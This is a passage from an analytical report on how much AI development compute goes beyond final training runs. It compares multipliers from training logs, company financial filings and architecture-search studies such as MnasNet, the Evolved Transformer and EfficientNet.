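BLOOM is a 176-billion-parameter language model released in 2022 by BigScience, an open collaboration. The final training run took 31% of the compute the project used on its main cluster, according to López-Rauhut and colleagues, who cite a separate study of the model's carbon footprint. That gives a *k* of 3.2, but only for work on that cluster. The model's own paper, *BLOOM* (2022), attributes about 37% of total emissions to the final run and the rest to intermediate training runs, evaluation and other processes, which gives a *k* of 2.7. The paper also mentions an estimate from the developers of OPT, a language model from Meta, that experiments, baselines and ablations roughly doubled their model's footprint.

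Two later papers cite the same source but disagree about how much development contributed to the environmental impact of the OLMo models that preceded Olmo 3. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) attributes at least half of the total footprint to development runs. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute two thirds of the impact to final training, which leaves one third for development.

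The source, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), supports the lower figure. The 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours (MWh), and the final runs used 913 MWh. Development therefore used 50% as much energy as the final runs, or one third of the combined total, so *k* is 1.5. The confusion comes from reading "50% of training" as "50% of everything". Even the 2026 paper on Olmo 3, which shares two authors with the earlier one, gives the old figure as about 50% of total compute, which makes the rise to 82% look smaller than it was.

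The result for the earlier models is somewhat different when measured in GPU-hours. Development took 680,000 of 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%, for a *k* of 1.7. But the 1.65 million probably leaves out some of the final runs. If the other 970,000 GPU-hours had used 913 MWh, each GPU would have drawn almost 800 watts on average, even after removing an allowance for cooling and other overheads, while an H100 draws at most 700 watts. The energy figure is therefore safer for these models.

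The list of final runs also includes six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. These count as development under the definitions used here, and reclassifying them raises *k* from 1.5 to 1.7.

The table below sets the projects side by side.

| Project | *k* | Unit | What the count covers and leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (2018) | about 2,000 | GPU-hours | All training jobs over 172 days, on two types of GPU; one training of the model counts as final |
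| OPT (2022) | about 2 | Emissions | The developers' rough estimate |
| BLOOM (2022) | 3.2 | Compute | Main cluster only |
| BLOOM (2022) | 2.7 | Emissions | All computation in the project, including evaluation |
| Earlier OLMo models (2025 paper) | 1.5 | Energy | Mainly pretraining; six unreleased models count as final |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 1.6 | GPU-hours | No later stages after mid-training |
| Olmo 3 (2026 paper) | 5.6 | GPU-hours | All training stages; no synthetic data generation |
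| Moshi (2026 paper) | above 25 | GPU-hours | Includes ablations done after the final runs; no data collection or processing |

The multipliers show no clear trend over time. The highest is the oldest, and those for the two projects with the most complete recent logs differ by a factor of about five. The developers of these projects chose to keep and share their records, so the projects may not be typical.

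### Whether the rise at OLMo is a trend

The OLMo models offer the best chance to see *k* change over time because they come from one laboratory. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase in *k* directly to having more stages, each with its own hyperparameters, data and design choices to test. They argue that a project that only does pretraining has one major development cycle, while Olmo 3 had at least six.

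Later training stages (fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning) don't explain the whole increase, because it remains when they are excluded. Pretraining and mid-training together took 6.56 million GPU-hours on Olmo 3, and 79.5% of that was development, which gives a *k* of 4.9. Including the later stages raises the development share by less than three percentage points.

The earlier count already included experiments with mid-training, so 4.9 is the fairer figure to compare with its 1.5 to 1.7. Even pretraining alone has a *k* of 3.2 in Olmo 3. Most of the rise therefore comes from more development on stages that both projects had, and added stages explain the rest.

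Energy use shows the same pattern. The 2026 paper includes an allowance for the rest of the server, but the 2025 paper does not. With that allowance removed, the final runs for Olmo 3 used about a fifth more energy than those for the earlier models, while development used about ten times as much.

Some of the difference may still come from what the researchers chose to count. The earlier total covers seven released models from more than one generation, so the search compute is spread over more final runs. It also includes a final run on LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer, although the paper reports running its own experiments on two other clusters, so development work for that model may be missing. Dropping this run and counting the unreleased models as development brings *k* to 1.8, still far below 4.9.

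The increase at this laboratory looks real, but two data points from one laboratory don't show what happened elsewhere. SmolLM3 came out in the same year as Olmo 3, and its count covers roughly the same stages as the count behind the 4.9 multiplier, but its own multiplier is only 1.6. Multipliers may differ simply because some teams have more GPUs and time to test ideas.

In the roughly one year between the technical reports on OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, *k* about tripled on matched stages. If *k* rose that fast across the whole field, total compute would fall only twofold a year, compared with the sixfold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues estimate for final-run compute. *k* can't keep tripling every year for long, though, since it would be above 130 after three more years.

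### Why GPU-hours are not operations

Fixed-score estimates measure training compute in FLOP, while most logs record GPU-hours, which include time GPUs spend waiting. The two are proportional only if every GPU does the same amount of arithmetic per hour, and power measurements from Olmo 3 show that the GPUs were not equally busy. Each GPU drew 620 to 649 watts during pretraining and 272 to 361 watts during preference optimization. In reinforcement learning, the GPUs that updated the model drew only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for others to finish generating answers.

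This could make *k* in FLOP quite different from *k* in GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues note that development work typically uses hardware less efficiently than final runs do. Its share of total FLOP would then be smaller than its share of GPU-hours, which contradicts their conclusion that counting operations would widen the gap between development and final runs. If development ran at half the efficiency of the final runs, Olmo 3's *k* would fall from 5.6 in GPU-hours to 3.3 in FLOP. Development's share of energy use is 80.9%, slightly below its 82.2% share of GPU-hours. Energy partly reflects how hard the chips are working, but it is not a count of operations, since chips also use power to move data.

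Moshi lacks even this check, because López-Rauhut and colleagues had no power measurements for individual runs. They assumed the GPUs were 95% busy throughout, but acknowledge that this may be too high for debugging and early experiments. If so, Moshi's multiplier is also lower in FLOP than in GPU-hours.

Hardware differences also make GPU-hours hard to compare across projects. LISA's developers used two types of GPU, both much slower than an H100, so its 240,000 GPU-hours represent far less arithmetic than 240,000 hours on H100s. The ratio of development to final-run GPU-hours within one project largely avoids this problem, as long as both use the same chips.

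GPU-hours can also include work that a FLOP estimate leaves out. In the logged Moshi runs, about 10% of compute went to evaluating the model during training, which does not update it. Estimates calculated from a model's design and data, like those of Erdil and Besiroglu, miss this compute even for the final run.

### How much of development is search

Some development compute plays no part in choosing the final recipe, and Moshi's logs make it possible to roughly separate this compute from search. Design and tuning took 71% of the project's compute, including work on ideas that Kyutai explored and dropped, which also counts as search. Design, tuning and the final runs together used about 20 times as much compute as the final runs alone, compared with a *k* of about 26 when all compute is counted. The difference went to debugging, failed runs, ablations and safety analyses.

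Kyutai and Hugging Face use "ablation" for different kinds of experiment, and not all of them count as search. Kyutai ran most of its ablations after training the final model, to support claims in its paper, so they did not help it reach the result. Hugging Face ran its ablations before and during training to decide what went into SmolLM3, so they count as search. They took 115,200 GPU-hours. Search and the main run together used 1.4 times the compute of the main run alone, or 1.6 times with debugging and the restart included.

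Inventing a method can take far more compute than using it. For LISA, Strubell and colleagues estimate that adapting the finished model to a new dataset takes 24 training jobs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is 24 times the compute of training the model once, but about 1% of the compute used to develop it.

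## Search costs inferred from company accounts

The largest developers do not publish training logs, but some report what they spend. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used such reports to estimate the share of a company's research and development (R&D) compute that goes to final runs. They covered OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, both of which listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Dividing 1 by that share gives *k*.

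| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | *k* in dollars | *k* in FLOP if development used chips half as efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 | 5.7 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | 2.7 |

The last column is an illustration, explained below. In Olmo 3's logs, 82.2% of GPU-hours went to development, and *k* is 5.6. Both values are within the range of the dollar figures.

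### From operations to dollars

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending in their listing documents, but not what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated that from the models.

They began by deciding which models each period's spending had paid for. Developers spend the money some months before a release, so Denain and Wu paired each period with the models released one quarter later. MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025, for example, goes with the models it released in 2025. They then took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars:

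cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum number of operations a chip can do per second. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10^14, the figure for Nvidia's H800, except for one MiniMax model trained in a faster, less precise number format. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that training achieves, which they estimate at 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Across the full ranges of utilization and price, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

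They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values to estimate how this uncertainty affects the shares. For models whose developers had disclosed too little, they also drew the FLOP from a range. In each repetition they used the same utilization and price for every model, because they think these depend mostly on the market and the period. An error in either assumption therefore affects all of a company's models and does not average out.

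The article gives two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoint of the appendix range is about a third of that of the main-text range, so each reinforcement learning operation would cost about three times as much. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of a model's operations, using the appendix range would raise the model's estimated cost by more than 40% and lower *k* accordingly. It is unclear which range produced the published shares.

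### The OpenAI figure

For OpenAI, Denain and Wu reused an earlier Epoch AI estimate based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1 billion on research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that the accounts spread the cost over those years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. Three years would make the total $6 billion and raise *k* to 12.5. If the $1 billion was the whole research cost, *k* would be 8.3. The documents also include projections for the last quarter of 2024.

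The estimate of spending on final training runs depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used to train it than about the number of FLOP, so it multiplied the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price per chip. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million, roughly four fifths of the $480 million that a 9.6% share implies for all of OpenAI's final runs.

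The search cost inferred from OpenAI's accounts depends heavily on what the company means by "training". Whitfill and Wu's *k* of 1.33 matches the reported $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training only if all $3 billion went to final runs. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs of released models took less than a sixth of that sum. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company divides spending between the two categories, so Epoch AI added them together.

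### What the spending includes

A *k* in dollars, like a *k* in GPU-hours, is probably higher than a *k* in FLOP, as Denain and Wu acknowledge, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do. The last column of the table assumes that development work has half the utilization of final runs, which halves *k* − 1. Some experiments also need a lot of hardware for very little arithmetic. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of better ways to split work across chips. Testing these may not require training a whole model, but it does require many GPUs.

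R&D spending also covers more than the search for released models' recipes, including synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never released. Some of this work will help with models that come out years later, and some will help with none. The company figures are therefore an upper estimate of the search behind a given set of models, except that they leave out whatever the companies had learned before the spending period began.

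Z.ai's figure covers fees paid to outside compute providers but leaves out hardware that the company owns. Including that hardware would raise *k*, though perhaps only slightly, since Denain and Wu think most of Z.ai's R&D runs on outside services.

The spending data also contain discrepancies. A separate comparison by Epoch AI lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu have for those quarters plus the one before. For Z.ai it lists $183 million in the first half of 2025. Subtracting that from Denain and Wu's $216 million leaves $33 million for the second half of 2024, so either spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next or the two sources count different things. If spending did rise that fast, a lag longer than one quarter would pair the same models with much lower spending and produce a much lower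 *k*.

MiniMax's multiplier depends mostly on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute the company has not disclosed. Denain and Wu estimate that this compute cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, although $18 million is 56% of the $32 million implied by a 22.6% share. Medians from a simulation don't have to add up, which may explain some of the difference. They consider the estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue.

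Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the final-run share to 12.2% and raises *k* to 8.2, with an interval from 4.3 to 15.6. This overstates *k* for the remaining models because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps its experiments. If Hailuo used a third of R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, *k* for the remaining models would be about 5.5.

Even with these problems, the accounts support the finding that final runs take a minority of R&D compute spending. Final runs would have to cost more than twice the central estimate at MiniMax, and more than five times the central estimate at OpenAI, to reach half of that spending. The accounts are much less useful for ranking the companies.

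### Whether followers can skip the search

Denain and Wu use the ranking to test the argument that companies need fewer experiments to catch up than to lead. A company at the frontier has many plausible research directions and has to run expensive experiments to find out which ones work at scale. A company further behind can read the leaders' papers, hear rumours, study how their models behave, train on their outputs, or just learn that something is possible. It should therefore be able to put a larger share of its compute into final runs, which would give it a lower *k*.

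MiniMax's 4.4 fits this prediction. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train on them. Z.ai's 8.1 is close to OpenAI's 10.4 and doesn't clearly fit. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The Hailuo estimate is a good reason to agree, since most of the gap between MiniMax and Z.ai disappears without that one family of models. The companies also differ in what they build and sell, and OpenAI's figures come from an earlier period.

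Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) draws a more definite conclusion from the same companies, arguing that knowledge from the frontier has not eliminated the cost of experimenting, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. That is true, but it doesn't show how much the two companies would have spent without that knowledge.

The multiplier is a poor measure of what a follower saves. If a follower matches an older frontier model with a tenth of the leader's experimental compute and a tenth of its final-run compute, it saves 90% of the total, but its multiplier *k* is the same as the leader's. Z.ai spent roughly $190 million outside its final runs and OpenAI about $4.5 billion, although their multipliers are similar. Measuring the saving would require comparing the total compute that a leader and a follower needed to reach the same capability,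 which nobody has done for these companies.

In a few cases, followers clearly did move quickly. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system called RoseTTAFold within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of the design. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2, though it scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. These compute figures cover final runs, so they don't show how much experimentation the academics avoided.

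Training on a stronger model's outputs can also move part of the cost out of a follower's R&D account. By the essay's rough estimate, MiniMax's exchanges with Claude could have supplied 100 billion tokens of training data, compared with about 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distill its R1 model into smaller ones. Claude generated MiniMax's data on Anthropic's chips. MiniMax may have paid for it as a customer, but depending on how it classified the payment, the cost might not appear under R&D compute. Its *k* could then look low partly because some of its development ran on another company's computers.

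DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that seemed to catch up cheaply, largely because its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each. According to the report, this covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. If DeepSeek's multiplier were between MiniMax's and Z.ai's, the full cost would be $25 million to $45 million. DeepSeek has not published the figures needed to check this.

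### Whether the multiplier has changed

Only a change in *k* affects the halving time, and a single year's accounts cannot show whether *k* is rising or falling. Comparing the company figures with older estimates is also unreliable. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) put the total compute for developing a model at roughly 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. All three company multipliers are above that range. But the paper's estimate covers individual models, while the accounts also include basic research and abandoned projects, so the difference could exist even if developers' habits had not changed.

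*k* has arguably fallen over the long run. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so they must now take up a larger share of it. If the same is true within companies, less compute is left for experiments relative to each final run. A decade ago, a leading laboratory's largest run may have used far less than a tenth of its compute.

OpenAI's 2024 accounts suggest that this share has not since become large. At about $390 million, GPT-4.5's final run would have accounted for about 6% of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on training, research and serving users. Growth in the size of final runs does not by itself reduce *k*. A company that moves from a $1 million run to a $100 million run can still carry out 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the final run. The experiments add half a final run's compute in both cases, so *k* stays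 at 1.5. However, fewer companies may be able to experiment near the scale of the largest models.

The closest thing to a time series covers two years at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run used less. If OpenAI's total spending on final runs stayed at $480 million, its *k* rose from 10.4 to almost 19. *k* would have stayed the same only if that spending had risen to about $860 million.

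Hardware estimates support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. R&D used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and spending figures suggest it used nearly three quarters in 2024, which implies that the capacity available for R&D roughly tripled. This makes a rise in *k* at OpenAI likely, but OpenAI may have trained other large models in 2025, and two years of data from one company are weak evidence about the field.

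Much better data on total spending became available on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. From the filing, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, up from at least $1.20 billion a year earlier. That is about a fivefold increase, so *k* would have stayed constant only if spending on final runs had also grown fivefold.

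The category also includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, which *k* excludes. If internal use grew faster than the rest of the category, the fivefold figure overstates the growth of development. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and, according to Tom's Hardware, doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. It hasn't published its models' training compute either, so applying Denain and Wu's method would mean guessing that number for every model.

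Anthropic amended the filing on November 2 to add third-quarter results, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* describes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending for that quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but this total includes the cost of serving customers. OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, but its audited accounts for 2025 reached the press. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports OpenAI's total costs as $34 billion, a figure far too broad to give a multiplier.

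Anthropic has shown that a company can sort its R&D compute by purpose. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things that developers should report. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026. A similar split between final runs and everything else would give *k* directly, but it would have to cover much more than a week, because each week's figure depends on whether a large final run is under way.

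## What architecture search and small-scale tuning cost

Company accounts do not separate the different kinds of search, but published budgets exist for two of them. Automated architecture search can raise the development multiplier because it can take hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as the final run. Tuning small models and copying the settings to a large one can lower the multiplier by cutting search compute to a few percent of the final run's.

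### How a program finds an architecture

Researchers give the program a menu of design choices, and the program repeats a loop: propose a network, train it briefly, score it, and use the score to make better proposals. *MnasNet* (2018), a Google paper on image classifiers for mobile phones, describes a typical version. Its menu covers the type of each layer, the number of layers in each block and similar choices, which allow about 10^13 different networks. A small neural network, the controller, picks from this menu. Each proposed network trains for five epochs on ImageNet and then takes a test on 50,000 images held back from training, while a real phone measures how long it needs per image. The score combines the two results:

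score = accuracy × (time per image ÷ target time)^−0.07

With this exponent, a network that takes twice as long must be about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, to get the same score. The controller then adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring choices more likely. The search tried about 8,000 networks, and only the 15 best went on to full training.

Stopping bad candidates early saves a lot of compute. In 2018, Google researchers searched through 15,000 candidates to find the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer. More than 13,000 candidates failed the first hurdle, a check after a short period of training. The search took 979 million training steps. Without hurdles, the same number of candidates would have taken 3.6 billion.

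### The dispute over the Evolved Transformer

This search became the standard example of wasteful AI research. Strubell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had emitted 284 tonnes of CO2 (626,155 pounds), about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, fuel included. In 2021, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues at Google and Berkeley, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The team included the researchers who ran the search, so it knew which hardware they had used and for how long.

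Both estimates start from the same 979 million steps. Strubell and colleagues multiplied these by the time the large Transformer takes per step on eight P100 GPUs. But the search had used a proxy task, a smaller stand-in for the real one that took less compute, with a smaller model and batch size. Patterson and colleagues then corrected for the hardware and the data centre.

| Correction | Reduces the estimate by a factor of |
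|---|---|
| Base-size Transformer instead of the large one | 2.3 |
| Batch size of 4,096 instead of 32,768 | 8 |
| More work per unit of energy on Google's TPU v2 chips than on P100s | 3.3 |
| Less energy for cooling and other overheads | 1.4 |
| Slightly more carbon per unit of electricity | 0.98 |
| All together, allowing for rounding | 88 |

Only the first two rows concern how much computation the search needed. Together they give a factor of 18.7, so the original estimate of compute was about 19 times too high. The rest of the 88-fold gap relates to energy and emissions.

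The 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues already contained a much better figure. Its cost table lists the search at 32,623 hours on a TPU, costing $44,000 to $147,000, and Patterson and colleagues arrive at 32,633 hours. But Strubell and colleagues had no public data on how much power a TPU draws, so they left the emissions in that row blank. The headline emissions figure came instead from the GPU row, where the same search costs $0.9 million to $3.2 million. Patterson and colleagues concede that the necessary details were scattered over several subsections of the original paper on the search.

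They also objected to how people used the number. Newspapers had presented it as the figure for training one model, whereas researchers run such a search once for a type of problem and a set of possible designs. *Once-for-All* (2019), a paper on adapting networks to different devices, likewise cites the five cars when it describes the compute needed to design and train a separate network for each case.

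Whether the search looks large depends on the model that uses its result. Patterson and colleagues measured 2.91 × 10^21 FLOP for the search and 1.03 × 10^19 FLOP for training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer to translate. For a single such model, *k* would be about 280. An ordinary Transformer needed 1.61 × 10^19 FLOP to reach the same accuracy, so the Evolved Transformer saves 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP each time it is trained. After about 500 trainings, the savings equal the compute used in the search.

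Google also used the Evolved Transformer for Meena, a chatbot that took 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The whole search used 2.6% as much compute. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the better architecture saved 48.5 tonnes of CO2 on Meena, 15 times what the search emitted. Their estimate implies that an ordinary Transformer would have emitted about 50% more than Meena did. In their translation measurements, the ordinary Transformer used only a third more energy, which would make the saving about 10 times the search's emissions. In either case, one large model was enough to offset the search, while it would have taken hundreds of small models to do the same.

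### The search behind EfficientNet

EfficientNet-b0, the last point on the AlexNet curve, is a small model found through a large architecture search. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) searched the same set of designs as *MnasNet* in a similar way, but scored candidates on the number of operations per image instead of their speed on a phone. The MnasNet search is therefore the best available guide to how much compute the EfficientNet search used.

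Even for that search, published figures disagree widely.

| Work | Cost given for the MnasNet search | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *MnasNet* | 6,912 TPU v2 device-hours | 64 devices for 4.5 days |
| *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* | about 91,000 GPU-hours | Outside estimate from the number of candidates |
| *DSNAS* | 40,000 GPU-hours | The device-hours multiplied by about 6 |
| *ScaleNet* | 91,000 TPU-hours | No calculation given |

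*Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) estimated that the MnasNet search took about 91,000 GPU-hours. It timed one epoch of MnasNet at 17 minutes on eight GPUs, then multiplied by five epochs and 8,000 candidates. *DSNAS* (2020), a paper on a faster search method, based its estimate on the hardware instead and got less than half as much. *ScaleNet* (2022) gives the first estimate's figure in TPU-hours, and also cites 91,000 TPU-hours as a lower bound for finding EfficientNet-b0. Someone appears to have changed the unit by accident. If a TPU device does the work of six GPUs, the error would overstate the compute sixfold. The overstatement would be smaller if *ScaleNet* means single cores, since a device can contain several.

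Counting operations is safer for a curve measured in FLOP. If Tan and Le's search had the same budget as MnasNet's, 8,000 candidates for five epochs each, and the average candidate was the size of EfficientNet-b0, the search took 40,000 epochs. Hernandez and Brown count the four epochs EfficientNet-b0 needs to match AlexNet, so the search would have used 10,000 times the compute of the run on the curve.

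In absolute terms, that is

40,000 epochs × 1.28 million images × 0.39 billion FLOP × 3 = 6.0 × 10^19 FLOP

or about 690 teraflop/s-days. The factor of three allows for the backward pass, as before. Full training of the 15 best candidates would add about 11% if each took 300 epochs, the length that *ScaleNet* uses for its own models.

Compared with ShuffleNet v2, each training of EfficientNet-b0 to AlexNet's accuracy saves 4.8 × 10^15 FLOP (10.8 − 6.0), or 0.056 teraflop/s-days. The total savings equal the search compute *S* after *S*/4.8 trainings, with *S* in units of 10^15 FLOP. For *S* = 60,000, that is about 12,500 trainings. The mislabelled column in Hernandez and Brown's paper lists the saving per training as 4.8 teraflop/s-days. Dividing the search compute of 690 teraflop/s-days by that figure gives 144 trainings, which is far too low.

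If the whole search were counted against a single training run, reaching AlexNet's accuracy with EfficientNet-b0 would take 225 times as much compute as AlexNet's final run, instead of 44 times less. Spread over 12,500 training runs, the search adds 4.8 units to each, which makes EfficientNet-b0 only as efficient as ShuffleNet v2.

The hardware figures give a still higher estimate. Patterson and colleagues measured 24.8 trillion operations per second for one TPU v2 chip in the Evolved Transformer search. At that speed, 6,912 hours would be 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, ten times the count above, or more if each device held several chips. But small phone networks probably use much less of these chips' capacity than Transformers do. The lower count also uses the same method for candidates that Hernandez and Brown use for the models on the curve, so it is the better one to compare with a saving of 4.8.

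It is hard to know whether people have trained EfficientNet-b0 12,500 times. Patterson and colleagues report that by 2021 programmers had made more than 4,000 copies of the public code for EfficientNet and a related family of object detectors. But a copy can be used for many training runs or none, and many users start from the trained parameters instead of training the model from scratch.

The calculation is unfair to EfficientNet because it counts no search compute for ShuffleNet, whose designers surely trained many versions that they discarded. Patterson and colleagues wanted to compare the Evolved Transformer's search with the work behind earlier architectures, but could not, because hardly anyone reports all the compute used to develop a model. *DSNAS*, for example, lists the search time of a hand-designed network only as "Manual".

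The calculation also uses too easy a target, the accuracy of a network from 2012, whereas Tan and Le were seeking high accuracy. At the accuracy of ResNet-50, Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold efficiency gain with EfficientNet-b1, the next model up, which needed 71 epochs, or about 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP. Each training run then saves 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP compared with ResNet-50, so the same search saves as much compute as it used after about 35 runs. This comparison favors EfficientNet because ResNet-50 was already an old design, but it shows that the break-even point depends strongly on the target accuracy.

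### How search became cheaper

Later methods reduced the compute needed for architecture search so much that the multiplier can be small. *FBNet* (2018) reports that its search took 216 GPU-hours, 421 times fewer than MnasNet's. That ratio relies on the outside estimate of 91,000 GPU-hours for MnasNet, and using the *DSNAS* figure would make it 185. *ProxylessNAS* (2018) claims to reduce search compute to about that of an ordinary training run. These methods train one large network that contains all the candidates, rather than thousands of separate networks, so the candidates share most of the computation.

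*ScaleNet* uses this approach to find a family of classifiers and reports its compute in full. The search took 485 GPU-days and the final training took 280, so *k* is 2.7. Patterson and colleagues mention another search at Google in which exploration took roughly as much compute as the final training, so *k* is about 2. These values are in the same range as the multipliers for BLOOM and OPT, whose developers did not rely on automated search in this way.

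However, a search method that uses less compute does not always reduce the total compute spent on search, because developers may run more searches. *FBNet* presents its low search compute as a reason to design a new network for each case, and shows that a network tuned for one model of phone runs faster on it than a network tuned for another. By its own figures, 421 such searches would use as much compute as the MnasNet search.

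Some searches also remained large. *Primer* (2021), another search for better Transformers, reports 1,145.8 TPU v2 days, only 16% less than the 1,360 days for the Evolved Transformer. Its estimated emissions are 36% lower, mostly because the electricity was cleaner. Its developers published the figure themselves, as Patterson and colleagues had advised, so others don't have to estimate it.

### Tuning small models and copying the settings

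Proxy tasks, the source of the confusion in the Evolved Transformer estimate, are also the main way to limit the compute used in a search. Large language models can take a month to train, as Patterson and colleagues note, so developers cannot run many full-size trials. They test their choices on a smaller model, on less data or for fewer steps, and assume that the best choice in these trials will also be the best at full size. The small trials only have to rank the candidates correctly, not predict their final accuracy.

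EfficientNet shows how this works for the size of a network. Tan and Le wanted to know how to spend extra compute: on more layers (depth), wider layers, or images with more pixels (resolution). They tied all three to a single number φ:

depth = α^φ, width = β^φ, resolution = γ^φ, with α × β² × γ² ≈ 2

Compute grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width and resolution, and raising φ by one roughly doubles it. Tan and Le searched for the three constants only at φ = 1, starting from EfficientNet-b0, and found α = 1.2 for depth, β = 1.1 for width and γ = 1.15 for resolution. They used the same constants for all the larger models, up to EfficientNet-b7. The compute used by the search stayed the same while the final training runs grew, so the search's share of the total shrank with each larger model.

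Tan and Le call this a "small grid search", but *ScaleNet* puts it at 1,714 TPU-days. That estimate assumes they tried every combination in steps of 0.01, which gives 10,285 networks at a sixth of a TPU-day each. The published constants are all multiples of 0.05, and a grid with steps of that size has only about 110 combinations under the same rule, which would take 18 TPU-days. As with the Evolved Transformer, an outsider's guess about one unreported detail, here the step size, changes the estimate by a factor of almost a hundred.

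Even 110 full trainings, at 300 epochs each, would use more compute than the architecture search itself. Including them would raise the number of trainings needed to break even at ResNet-50's accuracy from 35 to about 86.

The learning rate is harder to copy, because the best value normally changes as a network gets wider. A rate that suits a narrow model can make a wide one unstable. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) proposes a remedy called maximal update parametrization. It rescales each layer's starting parameters and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that one update changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. The best learning rate then stays nearly constant as width grows, so developers can find it on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one.

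Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, the size of a mid-range version of GPT-3. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model, so *k* is 1.07 if nothing else counts as development. For BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters, tuning took as much compute as one pretraining run, so *k* is 2. The share is smaller for the GPT-3-sized model because the gap between the small and large models is much wider. On the same amount of text, a 40-million-parameter model needs about 1/170 of the compute of a 6.7-billion-parameter one, so 7% would cover about a dozen full-length trials or many more short ones.

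Not everything found in a small trial carries over to a large model. Yang and colleagues do not expect settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, to transfer, since the best values depend on the amount of data as well as the model. In architecture search, *MnasNet* found that CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images popular for small trials, did not work as a stand-in for ImageNet once speed on a phone mattered. The search had to run on ImageNet itself, and it saved compute by stopping each model's training after five epochs. Tan and Le accept that searching for the constants directly around a large model might give better results, but consider the compute required too great.

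When the ranking of the candidates changes with size, the developer has to either search again nearer full scale or accept a worse recipe. Searching again adds to *k*. Accepting a worse recipe keeps *k* low but makes the final run less efficient, and the fixed-score estimate includes that lost efficiency.

### When search becomes a fixed cost

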